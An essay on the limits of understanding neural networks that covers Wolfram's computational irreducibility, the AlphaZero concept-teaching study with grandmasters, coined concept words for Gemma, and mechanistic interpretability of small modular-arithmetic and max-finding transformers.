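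Will Fleisher makes a similar argument about AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Some methods explain a network by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. Critics object that the simpler model works quite differently, so it merely rationalises what the network did. Fleisher replies that scientists' idealised models also misrepresent what they describe, but still give people real understanding.

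This defence works better for some explanations than for others. The ideal gas model ignores the attraction between molecules, but it is right that pressure comes from molecules hitting the walls. A simple model that only imitates a network's outputs may work nothing like the network. It is then more like the mistaken story about the two-unit network, which failed on inputs of ½. Physicists also know roughly when the gas law fails, such as when a gas is about to condense. A bank that uses a simple model to explain its loan decisions likewise needs to know where that model fails. The model might agree with the network for 99 percent of applicants, with most of the disagreements among the self-employed.

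A one-sentence explanation can leave out almost everything about a network and still accurately describe its method. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) includes an example by Gonçalves and Welchman, who trained a network to judge depth from pairs of pictures, one for each eye. The network has to match points in the two pictures that show the same point on an object. Gonçalves and Welchman traced the strength and sign of its weights and found that it mostly used negative weights to suppress wrong matches, where one might have expected positive weights that detect right ones.

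### Explaining the training instead

Perhaps people should explain how a network came to be rather than describe the finished product. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses a proposal to describe such a network by its architecture, training objective and learning rule. Its computations would then count as consequences of these three.

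The training data are the weak point of this proposal, because the weights also depend on them and they are far from compact. ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, contains more than a million labelled pictures. The training text of a modern language model is usually longer than its list of weights, so a description that includes the text is no shorter than the list.

Describing how a system was trained can still answer some questions well. If every boat in the training pictures was on water, that is probably why a classifier labels an empty harbour "boat". But describing the training poorly explains why a bank's network refused one particular loan. Training lowered the network's errors on past loans, but that is equally true for every application it accepted.

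Another problem is that training, like rule 30, applies a short rule over and over, so knowing the rule and the data doesn't tell us what will come out. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network for which researchers know every connection, the learning rule and the entire history of training. The paper leaves open how to get understanding from all this information.

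Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that training is itself a complex process, which even people with full access to it do not understand. They call this lack of understanding learning opacity and attribute it to feedback and to sensitivity to the starting weights and the training data.

In some systems, a small change in the starting point greatly changes the result. In one formula from population biology, each value x leads to the next value 4x(1 − x). After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.53, while 0.52 leads to about 0.996. Engineers usually draw a network's starting weights at random, and the range or distribution they draw from matters more than the exact weights. Kaiming He and colleagues found that one network learned its task when they drew the weights from one bell curve but failed when they used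 another that differed only in its spread. In experiments by Glorot and Bengio, a similar choice changed the error on new examples by up to 12 percentage points.

Feedback arises because each change to a weight depends on the current values of all the others, and so affects their later changes. Stein and Raidl suggest this may be one reason nobody has a manageable theory of how individual weights develop in realistic networks. Researchers therefore try to generalise from experiments, but others have been unable to reproduce some of the results.

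The training examples and their order also affect what a network learns. Bengio and colleagues trained a network to distinguish rectangles, ellipses and triangles, starting with the easier squares, circles and equilateral triangles. How well it did on new shapes depended on when they switched to the harder ones. Koh and Liang altered a single training picture so slightly that people could not see the difference. A network retrained on the altered data changed its answer for 16 of 30 test pictures.

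Even experts often cannot predict the general effect of a different starting range or data set without running the training, so they fail de Regt's test of recognising consequences without exact calculation. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, meaning that people could not remove its sources without changing how networks learn. This is weaker than Wolfram's claim that no shortcut exists.

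A sensitive process can still be understood, and researchers have partly explained some of these effects. In some kinds of network, a unit's output barely changes once its input is far above or below zero, so training hardly adjusts the weights that lead into it. A badly chosen range of starting weights puts many units in this state, and the network learns slowly or not at all. Kaiming He and colleagues calculated how the size of the signals changes from layer to layer and used the result to choose the spread of starting weights that worked, so they had a reason to expect it to help.

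Stein and Raidl suggest that coarse-graining might make training easier to understand. Engineers already do something similar when they use small training runs to forecast the final loss of a much larger one, often quite accurately, without predicting its weights. But we can't tell from the loss what the model has learned.

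## Learning new concepts in order to understand

How long an explanation has to be also depends on what the listener already knows. Wolfram gives the example of explaining a modern drone. Someone from the Stone Age would find the explanation very hard to follow, but a few sentences might be enough for someone from fifty years ago, who had already seen helicopters and model aeroplanes. Learning the missing concepts takes time, but people can then reuse them in later explanations.

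In Wolfram's view, people cannot predict what an irreducible system will do without running it step by step. More hopefully, he also thinks they can name the structures that recur in it and use those names to reason about it.

### Naming what recurs

Wolfram says that to explain a complicated automaton, we would catalogue the larger structures that keep appearing instead of describing the colours of individual cells. Cook's proof about rule 110 relies on such structures, called particles, because nobody could follow it cell by cell. Such a catalogue is always partial, because some details fit none of the structures. Cataloguing is easier in one way for an automaton than for animals, because an automaton's structures repeat exactly, while two tigers are only very similar.

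Concepts also make further concepts possible. People who had seen water, blood and oil still had to group them as liquids before they could ask how liquids differ in viscosity.

Naming the repeated parts shortened Wolfram's fourth-degree formula, and a smaller formula shows what else a name can do. One solution of x³ + px + q = 0 is

∛(−q/2 + √(q²/4 + p³/27)) + ∛(−q/2 − √(q²/4 + p³/27))

If we call the expression under both square roots D, the formula becomes ∛(−q/2 + √D) + ∛(−q/2 − √D), which is shorter. The sign of D also determines how many real solutions there are: one if D is positive and three if it is negative. For x³ + x = 0, D is 1/27 and the only real solution is 0. For x³ − x = 0, D is −1/27 and the solutions are −1, 0 and 1. Someone who knows this can reason about an equation without solving it, which is what de Regt's test requires. The lemmas in Wolfram's logic proof also shorten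 the proof, but nobody has found a second use of this kind for them.

Wolfram says that nobody can finally settle which things to group into a concept without foreseeing everything people might do with it. James Clerk Maxwell's work on electromagnetism is a famous case of a concept with unforeseen uses. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how he replaced the mid-nineteenth century's patchwork of separate laws for electricity and magnetism with four short equations. These implied that electromagnetic waves could travel through space, including low-frequency waves that no one had yet detected and that people later used for radio. The essay argues that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly without ever leading to radio. That is speculation, but it shows why someone with perfect predictions might still want better concepts.

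### Which theorems deserve a name

Wolfram used to assume that textbooks name the theorems they do largely by historical accident. He tested this on basic logic by listing the true theorems about AND, OR and NOT from shortest to longest and marking each one that does not follow from those before it. For instance, he would mark "p AND p = p", because it does not follow from "p = p", but not "(p AND p) AND p = p", because using the previous theorem twice proves it. Most theorems are trivial extensions of this kind. Only 14 gave new information, and they are almost exactly the ones that textbooks name.

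The match is striking, but logic is a favourable case. A few laws are enough to prove all the others, so after a while the list contains nothing new. Textbook authors also look for short laws from which students can derive the rest, which may explain much of the agreement. And the result depends on the choice of operations. When Wolfram repeated the exercise with NAND, he got a list of six theorems. One is p·q = q·p, but he had to translate most of the others before he could see how they were related to familiar laws, such as the law that "not not p" equals p.

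Wolfram also found that the lemma his theorem-proving program used most in its proofs of the first thousand NAND theorems was p·p = p·((p·p)·p). The part in the outer brackets is always true, so the right-hand side is a roundabout way of writing "not p". The lemma suits the program's methods, but Wolfram does not find it helpful for people.

He then let the program assume some shorter lemmas and measured how many steps this saved:

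| Added lemma | Effect on the thousand proofs |
|---|---|
| p·q = q·p | Often saves nearly 100 steps |
| (p·p)·(p·p) = p | Saves much less, and makes some proofs longer |
| (p·p)·(q·p) = p | Saves a fair amount, but less than p·q = q·p |
| p·q = q·p and (p·p)·(q·p) = p together | Saves steps more consistently, but many long proofs remain |

An extra assumption cannot make the shortest proof longer, so in the second case the program must have searched in a worse direction. This is one reason not to treat the test as a measure of understanding. The test counts the steps one program takes, and Wolfram could hardly follow even a nine-step proof about NAND. Still, it is encouraging that the lemma that helped the program most is also one that people find natural.

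### A list that never ends

Wolfram expects useful concepts to be like these lemmas, with a few helping a lot and the rest helping less and less. He reports that in a large collection of mathematics papers, the frequency of theorems follows Zipf's law almost perfectly. Under this law, the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The three most common theorems are the central limit theorem, the implicit function theorem and Fubini's theorem. He guesses that the distinctions neural networks make follow a similar pattern. If so, people who learn a few of them will understand part of what the networks do, but never all of it.

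If there were a million concepts and their frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, the ten most common would account for about 20 percent of all uses, the top hundred for 36 percent and the top thousand for 52 percent. Each tenfold increase in the number of concepts people learn adds about 16 percentage points. If the list grew without end, the share covered by any fixed number of concepts would fall towards zero, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But if the frequencies fell only slightly faster than this, a finite number of concepts could cover 99 percent of uses, even with an endless list. Wolfram's guess is too imprecise for us to tell which of these is true of neural networks. Frequency is also a doubtful guide to what is worth learning, as the most popular NAND lemma shows.

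How much people could learn from such a list depends on how much a mind can hold. Wolfram took up this question in his 2025 essay "What If We Had Bigger Brains?" and discussed it with the physicist Brian Keating on Into the Impossible, in *Are Humans Smart Enough to Understand the Universe?*. He described the brain as mainly a device for compression, which reduces signals from millions of receptors in the eyes and skin to a decision, roughly ten times a second, about what to do next. He traced this back to the first animals that could move, which had to go either left or right. He said that people care about the things such minds can deal with, and called this a kind of prison, because many other computations behave in ways people can't understand.

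In 2018 he had been less worried about capacity, because a new concept often replaces many old ones. Someone who clicks an icon to start a program doesn't need to know how the operating system works. He guessed that the number of abstract concepts worth learning might therefore stay about the same throughout history, which would let people keep understanding new things without bigger brains. But a concept that lets people ignore details helps only when they don't want those details explained. The person who clicks the icon still doesn't understand the operating system, and will notice this when the computer crashes.

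Past success may also make concepts look more powerful than they are. In the conversation with Keating, Wolfram pointed out that Newton applied mathematics to mechanics, where it worked, and would have been completely stuck if he had tried to explain turbulent fluids.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Wolfram's proposal implies that people could learn some of the distinctions inside a neural network. The best test so far used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

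AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. When the search prefers one continuation to another, Schut and colleagues assume that some concept accounts for the difference. For example, the chosen moves may give the pieces more freedom. At each move they record the outputs z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on of the units in one layer of the network. They then look for weights v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on such that the score

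v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + …

is at least as high for the chosen continuation as for the rejected one at every move. Leaving aside the useless solution in which every weight is zero, they prefer weights whose absolute values have the smallest total, which tends to make most of them zero. The resulting list of weights stands for the concept. A concept that no weighted sum can capture would escape this method.

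The researchers tested the method on concepts that people had already named. The scores were in the right order for 99 percent of new examples when the concept was the presence of a certain piece, but for only 76 percent with a more varied set of concepts from the chess program Stockfish. When the researchers strengthened some known concepts inside the network, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on those themes. The network therefore seems to use these concepts when it chooses a move.

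The search produced many candidates, and Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. One filter kept a concept only if AlphaZero could teach it to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 percent of the concept's positions. They trained the student on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved significantly less. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

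The other filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded how the network responded to 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from top-level human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the responses to AlphaZero's games than from the responses to human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates passed both filters. This is a reasonable test of whether an idea is rare in human games, but players may know ideas that they seldom use.

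Grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Additional puzzles solved |
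|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

The players did not receive names or definitions for the concepts. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the position around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then profitably give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade players normally avoid. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's bishop move clever. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

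Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. This description is vague enough to fit a lot of good chess. They acknowledge that provoking a weakness with a bishop is not new, but suggest that combining it with the queen sacrifice may be. Another concept apparently could not be learned from so few examples. One player found AlphaZero's move for it before the lesson, but in a puzzle afterwards considered the right move and rejected it.

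All four players improved, but the gains total only 11 puzzles out of 52. The players solved different puzzles before and after the lesson, and Schut and colleagues note that the difficulty may have varied. They could have controlled for this by giving half the players the two sets in reverse order. They also describe no control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, although they made this comparison for the student network. Without it, we can't rule out that the players mainly learned to expect strange-looking moves in this test. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose a different one.

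### Coining words for machine concepts

The AlphaZero study avoided having to name concepts by teaching them through examples. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose that people coin words for machine concepts and for human concepts that they want machines to follow. They argue that such words should be neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be useful, and a word like "thing" conveys almost nothing.

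Hewitt and colleagues also hope new words will make researchers less likely to see human ideas where there are none. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found that a single unit in a network tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new label, such as "sentiment" with a small M for machine, as a reminder that what it tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

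Their experiments used Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers. Hewitt and colleagues added a new word and trained only its list. They trained it on pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, so that the new word came to stand for the difference between them. Because the model's other weights stayed the same, a user who leaves the word out gets the original model.

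One new word meant keeping a response to a requested length. Gemma never complied on the test requests when asked in ordinary English for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, but it complied much more often when the request used the new word.

Another word stood for variety. In one test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten attempts 69 percent of the time. Without the word, Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7 and had only about a 20 percent chance of finding the number within 100 attempts. With the word, its guesses were much more varied.

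These two words convey human wishes to a machine, and only the third was meant to teach people something about the model. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word for the ones it rated highly. They then asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this new sense, or "extremely not" good. The average scores were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, a modest difference, though Gemma gives almost everything a 4. The training had included no examples with "not", so the word combined with ordinary language as they had hoped. The responses showed that Gemma's idea of a good tiramisu recipe is effusive and uses rich language, while its idea of a very bad response is a refusal.

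The last sentence explains Gemma's preference in ordinary English. If we can always do this, we don't need new words. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a description may be possible but too long to use. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we could not form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument for naming a concept once people understand it. But someone can use the new word to get better responses without knowing what it means, much as Wilkenfeld's button-pusher can get predictions. Hewitt and colleagues accept that coining words does not show whether an explanation is faithful, and they judge a word by whether it communicates something useful.

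### Using a concept and explaining it

Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* says that today's top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation because they study with chess programs, although the programs often play in ways that people cannot follow. Better play is therefore weak evidence that a player understands the reasons for it. The grandmasters' comments in the AlphaZero study are better evidence, since some of them explained why a move worked. But it is hard to judge how complete their understanding was, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*.

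Been Kim, who worked on both the AlphaZero study and the proposal for new words, accepts that scientists need more than this. According to 72news.ru, she says that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, and that a scientist would hardly be satisfied with solving problems without being able to explain the method to colleagues. In chess, researchers can check a player's answer quickly and fairly reliably against AlphaZero's move. A physicist who learns a concept from a network may have to wait years for an experiment, and even a successful prediction would not show that the physicist had understood the concept correctly.

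Mario Krenn worries about solutions in physics that no physicist can understand, a prospect he calls the "dystopia of future science". He has proposed teaching as a test of understanding, since someone who understands a result should be able to teach it. For the AlphaZero study, this would mean asking one of the grandmasters to explain a concept to a strong player who had never seen AlphaZero's analysis, then testing that player on new puzzles. The grandmaster would have to give reasons, because examples alone can pass on a skill that neither teacher nor student can explain, as they did when AlphaZero taught an earlier version of itself.

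Some machine concepts may be impossible to teach because they have no compact human equivalent. In *A conversation with Claude*, Noahpinion argues that science has relied on laws short enough to write down and pass on, but that nature may also contain useful patterns too complex for anyone to hold in mind. AI systems might use these patterns without being able to explain them to us, just as we couldn't teach quantum mechanics to a dog. People, unlike dogs, can build new concepts on earlier ones over many generations, which weakens the comparison. Still, some patterns may have no shorter description at any level of abstraction, just as most strings of bits have none.

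The AlphaZero study does not show how common such concepts are. The grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed a teachability test, so their results do not cover the ones that failed. We also cannot assume that the 97.6 percent removed by that test were beyond human understanding, because many of the original candidates were already familiar or applied to only a single position.

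## Whether small trained networks contain a mechanism people can follow

People can learn concepts from a network only if its calculations are organised around concepts. Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024), doubts that they usually are. He thinks training picks out some complicated computation that "just happens to achieve the right results", rather than an identifiable mechanism of the kind an engineer would arrive at. Small systems are the best place to test this, because researchers can examine every part of them.

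### A grid that lasts fifty steps

Wolfram replaces the neural network with a grid of black and white cells. A program computes each row from the row above, as in a cellular automaton, but each place in the grid uses one of two rules, and these choices serve as the weights. In his main example, the rules are 4 and 146. Under rule 4, a cell is black only if it was black and both its neighbours were white. Rule 146, discussed under coarse-graining, turns a black cell white if both its neighbours are white.

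The goal is a pattern that starts from one black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. The program switches the rule at one randomly chosen place, runs the grid again, and keeps the switch unless the lifetime is now further from 50. This simple search succeeds. Different runs produce different grids, and in most of them the pattern is irregular and no one can identify why it dies at the right moment.

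Yet a simple solution uses rule 4 everywhere except the centre of row 50, where it uses rule 146. Rule 4 keeps the single black cell black and its neighbours white, so the pattern stays the same until row 50. There, rule 146 turns the black cell white because both its neighbours are white. Every cell is now white, and both rules keep it that way. It is easy to see why this pattern lasts as long as it does and how to make one that lasts 70 steps.

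Wolfram reports that the random search normally misses this solution. This is probably because the solution is so rare. It fixes the rule at three places in each of 50 rows, and by a rough count only one random grid in 10⁴⁵ has the right rule at all 150. The search also doesn't favor it, because a messy grid that lasts 50 steps scores just as well.

The result depends on the search method. In a similar task with different rules, Wolfram had the program try every possible switch at each step and make the one that helped most. Starting from a uniform grid, the program found a solution he calls "mechanical". But when he used this method to train a grid on a numerical function with sudden jumps, the search almost always got stuck, while random switching usually succeeded.

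### What Wolfram infers about power

In the essay's closing section, Wolfram says that people can know in advance what a system will do only if they build it from processes that have shortcuts, which keeps it from using the full power of computation. He therefore thinks machine learning would probably lose the kind of success it has had if engineers allowed only understandable solutions. He compares training to building a wall from stones that happen to be lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available.

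Wolfram's experiments show that training can settle on an incomprehensible solution even when an understandable one exists, but not that the incomprehensible one is more powerful. In the 50-step task, the simple grid performs perfectly, so an understandable solution need not perform worse, though it may be harder to find. Wolfram also says we can expect the processes in his grids to be computationally irreducible, but he does not prove that they are.

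Wolfram's 2024 essay says that neural networks get their power from irreducible computation, while his 2023 essay on ChatGPT said that they are poor at it. The two claims are compatible because, as he notes in the 2024 essay, using some irreducible process is different from carrying out a particular one. If the goal is a pattern that lasts 50 steps, any of a great many irregular patterns will do. But computing row 1,000 of rule 30 requires the right colour for every cell, so a different irreducible process is no help.

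However, reconciling the essays this way weakens the trade-off. If networks do well at tasks that many different programs can do more or less correctly, some of those programs may be simple. We have to look inside trained networks to find out whether training produces simple programs.

### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo a prime p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p, so 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on this task with p = 113. They gave it the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no information about their order, and showed it 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it quickly became almost perfect on the pairs it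 had never seen. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement grokking.

By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers on circles and adds angles. We can follow the method with p = 7 and one circle. Each number n has the angle n × 360°/7, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. If A and B are the angles of the two inputs, it combines them using identities from school trigonometry:

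- cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
- sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 3, the cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434. For 5, they are −0.223 and −0.975. The identities give 0.623 and 0.782, which are the cosine and sine for 1. The network then scores each candidate answer, whose angle we can call C, by computing cos(A + B)cos C + sin(A + B)sin C. This equals cos(A + B − C), so it is largest when the candidate is right:

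| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With 113 numbers on a circle, neighbouring positions score almost the same, so the network adds the scores from five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five. On one circle, each number is 14 places on from the one before, so an answer that is wrong by 8 is 112 places from the right one, one short of a full turn, and scores 0.998. On another circle, where the spacing is 35 places, the same answer scores −0.990.

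The network is a transformer, the type behind most language models. The trigonometric identities require products as well as weighted sums. A transformer's attention step mixes information from different positions by multiplying the information from each position by a proportion that is also calculated from the input.

### How the researchers checked the account

An account like this could fit the outputs without describing how the network computes them, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the waves inside the network. They found that the weights turning the last hidden units into scores consist almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each circle. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a simple formula built from the waves of a single circle.

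They also altered the network. Replacing the outputs of those 433 units with the formulas raised the loss by 3 percent and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing the waves of any one of the five circles from the scores seriously harmed performance. Removing everything except those waves reduced the loss by 70 percent, so the parts the account leaves out were slightly harming performance. These tests are better evidence than the fit, because someone with the wrong mechanism would be unlikely to predict all these effects.

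Four more networks, with different random starting weights, used the same method with different circles. In this case people can reason about a trained network much as Wolfram's standard requires, and mathematicians already knew the method.

### Clocks and pizzas

Similar networks do not all use this method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call it the clock, and they found another, the pizza. They trained networks on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed to always mix the two inputs equally. The networks with fixed attention could not easily multiply. The one they studied most closely still placed the numbers on circles, but it used the midpoint between the two inputs.

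A clock face shows how this works. The pairs 1 and 5, and 2 and 4, both add up to 6, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 3. The pair 7 and 11 adds up to 18, which is also 6 on a clock, and its midpoint lies in the direction of 9, on the same line through the centre. Pairs with the same sum always have midpoints on one line, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. To find the sum, the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint.

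The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines meet. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the midpoints of nearly opposite pairs are so close to the centre that errors are likely. When Zhong and colleagues left this network with only one circle, it got 32.8 percent of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 percent, and with all six it got every sum right.

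This weakness let them tell the methods apart, because only a pizza network's score for the right answer should depend on the distance between the inputs. When they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its scores. The clock formula still accounted for about 75 percent, although the network does not use the clock method. An explanation can therefore fit most of a network's behaviour and still describe the wrong mechanism.

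Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with amounts of attention between none and full. Those with little attention mostly used the pizza algorithm and those with more mostly used the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, this boundary occurred at a higher level of attention.

One result is more favourable to Wolfram. Of the one-layer networks that answered every test sum correctly, only 34 percent arranged the numbers in clean circles. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was 6 to 12 percent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or in three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left them for later study. Their definition of a clean circle was strict, so some of these networks may use an untidy version of a known method. Others may have no mechanism people can follow.

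### A mechanism hidden by the wrong coordinates

Research on multiplication is a reason not to give up too soon on understanding such networks. Earlier researchers found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use waves of every frequency at once, which suggested a less intelligible method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had looked for the wrong kind of wave.

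The idea is to relabel each number by the power to which one must raise a fixed number to get it. Modulo 7, we can use powers of 3:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

To multiply 5 by 6, we add their powers, 5 and 3, to get 8. Powers repeat after six, so 8 is the same as 2, and for the power 2 the table gives the answer 2. This is correct, because 30 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The network also turns multiplication into addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* analyses the network using these labels and reports that only a few frequencies matter and that the hidden units fall into clear groups.

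The network looked disordered, but relabelling revealed an orderly structure. It helped the researchers that mathematicians have known this relabelling for centuries. If a network relied on a structure that nobody had discovered, people might think it was disordered and worked only by luck.

The circular method also appears in a quite different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds that an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures combines waves using trigonometric identities.

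### Measuring an explanation by the proof it allows

An explanation of a network may sound complete and still leave out a lot. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how much an explanation covers by how short a proof of the network's accuracy it makes possible.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, and the networks were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. The attention step gives more weight to larger numbers, and the network copies the numbers that get the most weight. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. For example, if the input is 7, 12, 40 and 41, 41 gets about 77 percent of the weight, 40 gets almost all the rest, and the network answers 41.

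Someone who knows nothing about the mechanism can still prove how accurate the network is by running it on all 16.8 million inputs. Someone who understands it can check far fewer cases, but a proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compared many proofs, including these three:

| What the proof relies on | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
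|---|---|---|
| Nothing but trying every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| How the network divides into parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the mechanism inside each part | 2 million | 70.2% |

Knowing how the network divides into parts makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. But the shortest of the three proofs guarantees only 70 percent accuracy for networks that make about one mistake in 1,250 inputs. Each part contains small irregularities that the explanation does not cover. They do little harm in practice, but nobody knows how they combine, so the proof has to cover the case where they all push towards the wrong answer. Gross and colleagues expect these errors to be a serious obstacle, because the worst case grows quickly from one part of a network to the next.

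So "it looks for the largest number and copies it" explains well what the network does, but not why it is so rarely wrong. Researchers' usual checks could easily miss this gap. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents such proofs as a way to judge any account of a network's mechanism, since they favor accounts that are both accurate and simple.

This measure is limited because the result also depends on the prover's skill. When Gross and colleagues left one technique out of the shortest of these proofs, the guarantee fell from 70 to 35 percent with about the same amount of computation. It is also limited because nobody reads two million operations; a person understands the reasoning behind the proof and leaves the arithmetic to a computer.

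### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on simple logical tasks. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, was trained to detect whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It was so small that they could try every group of units as a possible location for the mechanism.

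Two rival explanations fit the two-unit network described earlier, which does the same task. In the first, unit h₁ detects "at least one", unit h₂ detects "both", and the output means "at least one but not both". In the second, h₁ counts the ones, so its value already shows when there is exactly one, and the output depends on h₁ alone. Both explanations match the network's output on all four inputs.

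We can choose between the two explanations by interfering with the network. Suppose we run it on 1 and 0 but replace h₂ with its value for 1 and 1. The output falls from 1 to −1, and we count anything below zero as "no". The explanation in terms of "both" predicts this change to "no", whereas the other predicts that changing h₂ makes no difference.

Méloux and colleagues used swaps of this kind to test only two candidate algorithms on their network. Both passed perfectly, so the swaps did not show which algorithm the network used. Each algorithm also fitted several different groups of units. When they instead began by looking for parts of the network that could do the task alone, they found many, and each had several possible interpretations.

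One can reply that this task is unusually easy to fit because it has only four inputs. An explanation of addition modulo 113 has to fit 12,769 pairs of inputs and a score for each of 113 answers to every pair, which rules out many more rival explanations. But Zhong and colleagues could reject the clock algorithm for some of their networks only because they had thought of the pizza algorithm. Researchers who test only one explanation may never learn that another fits better.

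Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if people only want to predict or control a network. This is reasonable for many purposes, but it drops the requirement that an explanation be faithful to the network. If two explanations attribute an answer to different units, they can't both completely describe how the network reached it.

### Conditions for a legible mechanism

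Nanda and colleagues trained the arithmetic networks with weight decay, which Wolfram's search lacked. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step unless the examples push it back up. A network can memorise its training pairs, but this takes larger weights as the number of pairs grows. The circular method takes the same weights however many pairs there are. With enough pairs, it needs smaller weights than memorising, so weight decay favours it.

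They could watch this happen. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Over the next 8,000, the circular method gradually formed while performance on new pairs stayed poor. Weight decay then removed what was left of the memorised answers, and only at this stage did performance on new pairs suddenly improve. When they changed the conditions of training, they got different results:

| Condition | Result |
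|---|---|
| 10 or 20% of the pairs | Memorises and doesn't generalise within 40,000 passes |
| 30 to 50% of the pairs | Memorises first, then generalises |
| 60% of the pairs or more | Generalises at once |
| No weight decay or similar pressure | Memorises only |
| Units switched off at random instead of weight decay | Can generalise, but with a less tidy mechanism |
| Modulus 53 and the usual weight decay | Memorises only |
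| Modulus 53 and five times the weight decay | Memorises first, then generalises |

With modulus 53 there are fewer pairs to memorise, so it probably takes more pressure to make memorising worse than generalising. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that for polynomials modulo a prime, which are a harder task, training on a small share of the data makes generalising especially slow and difficult.

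Wolfram's search keeps changes that make no difference, so nothing removes the unneeded ones. Adding a small penalty for each use of rule 146 would test whether the one-cell solution then appears more often. His essay doesn't describe such an experiment, and until someone tries it, the messy grids may reflect his search more than training in general.

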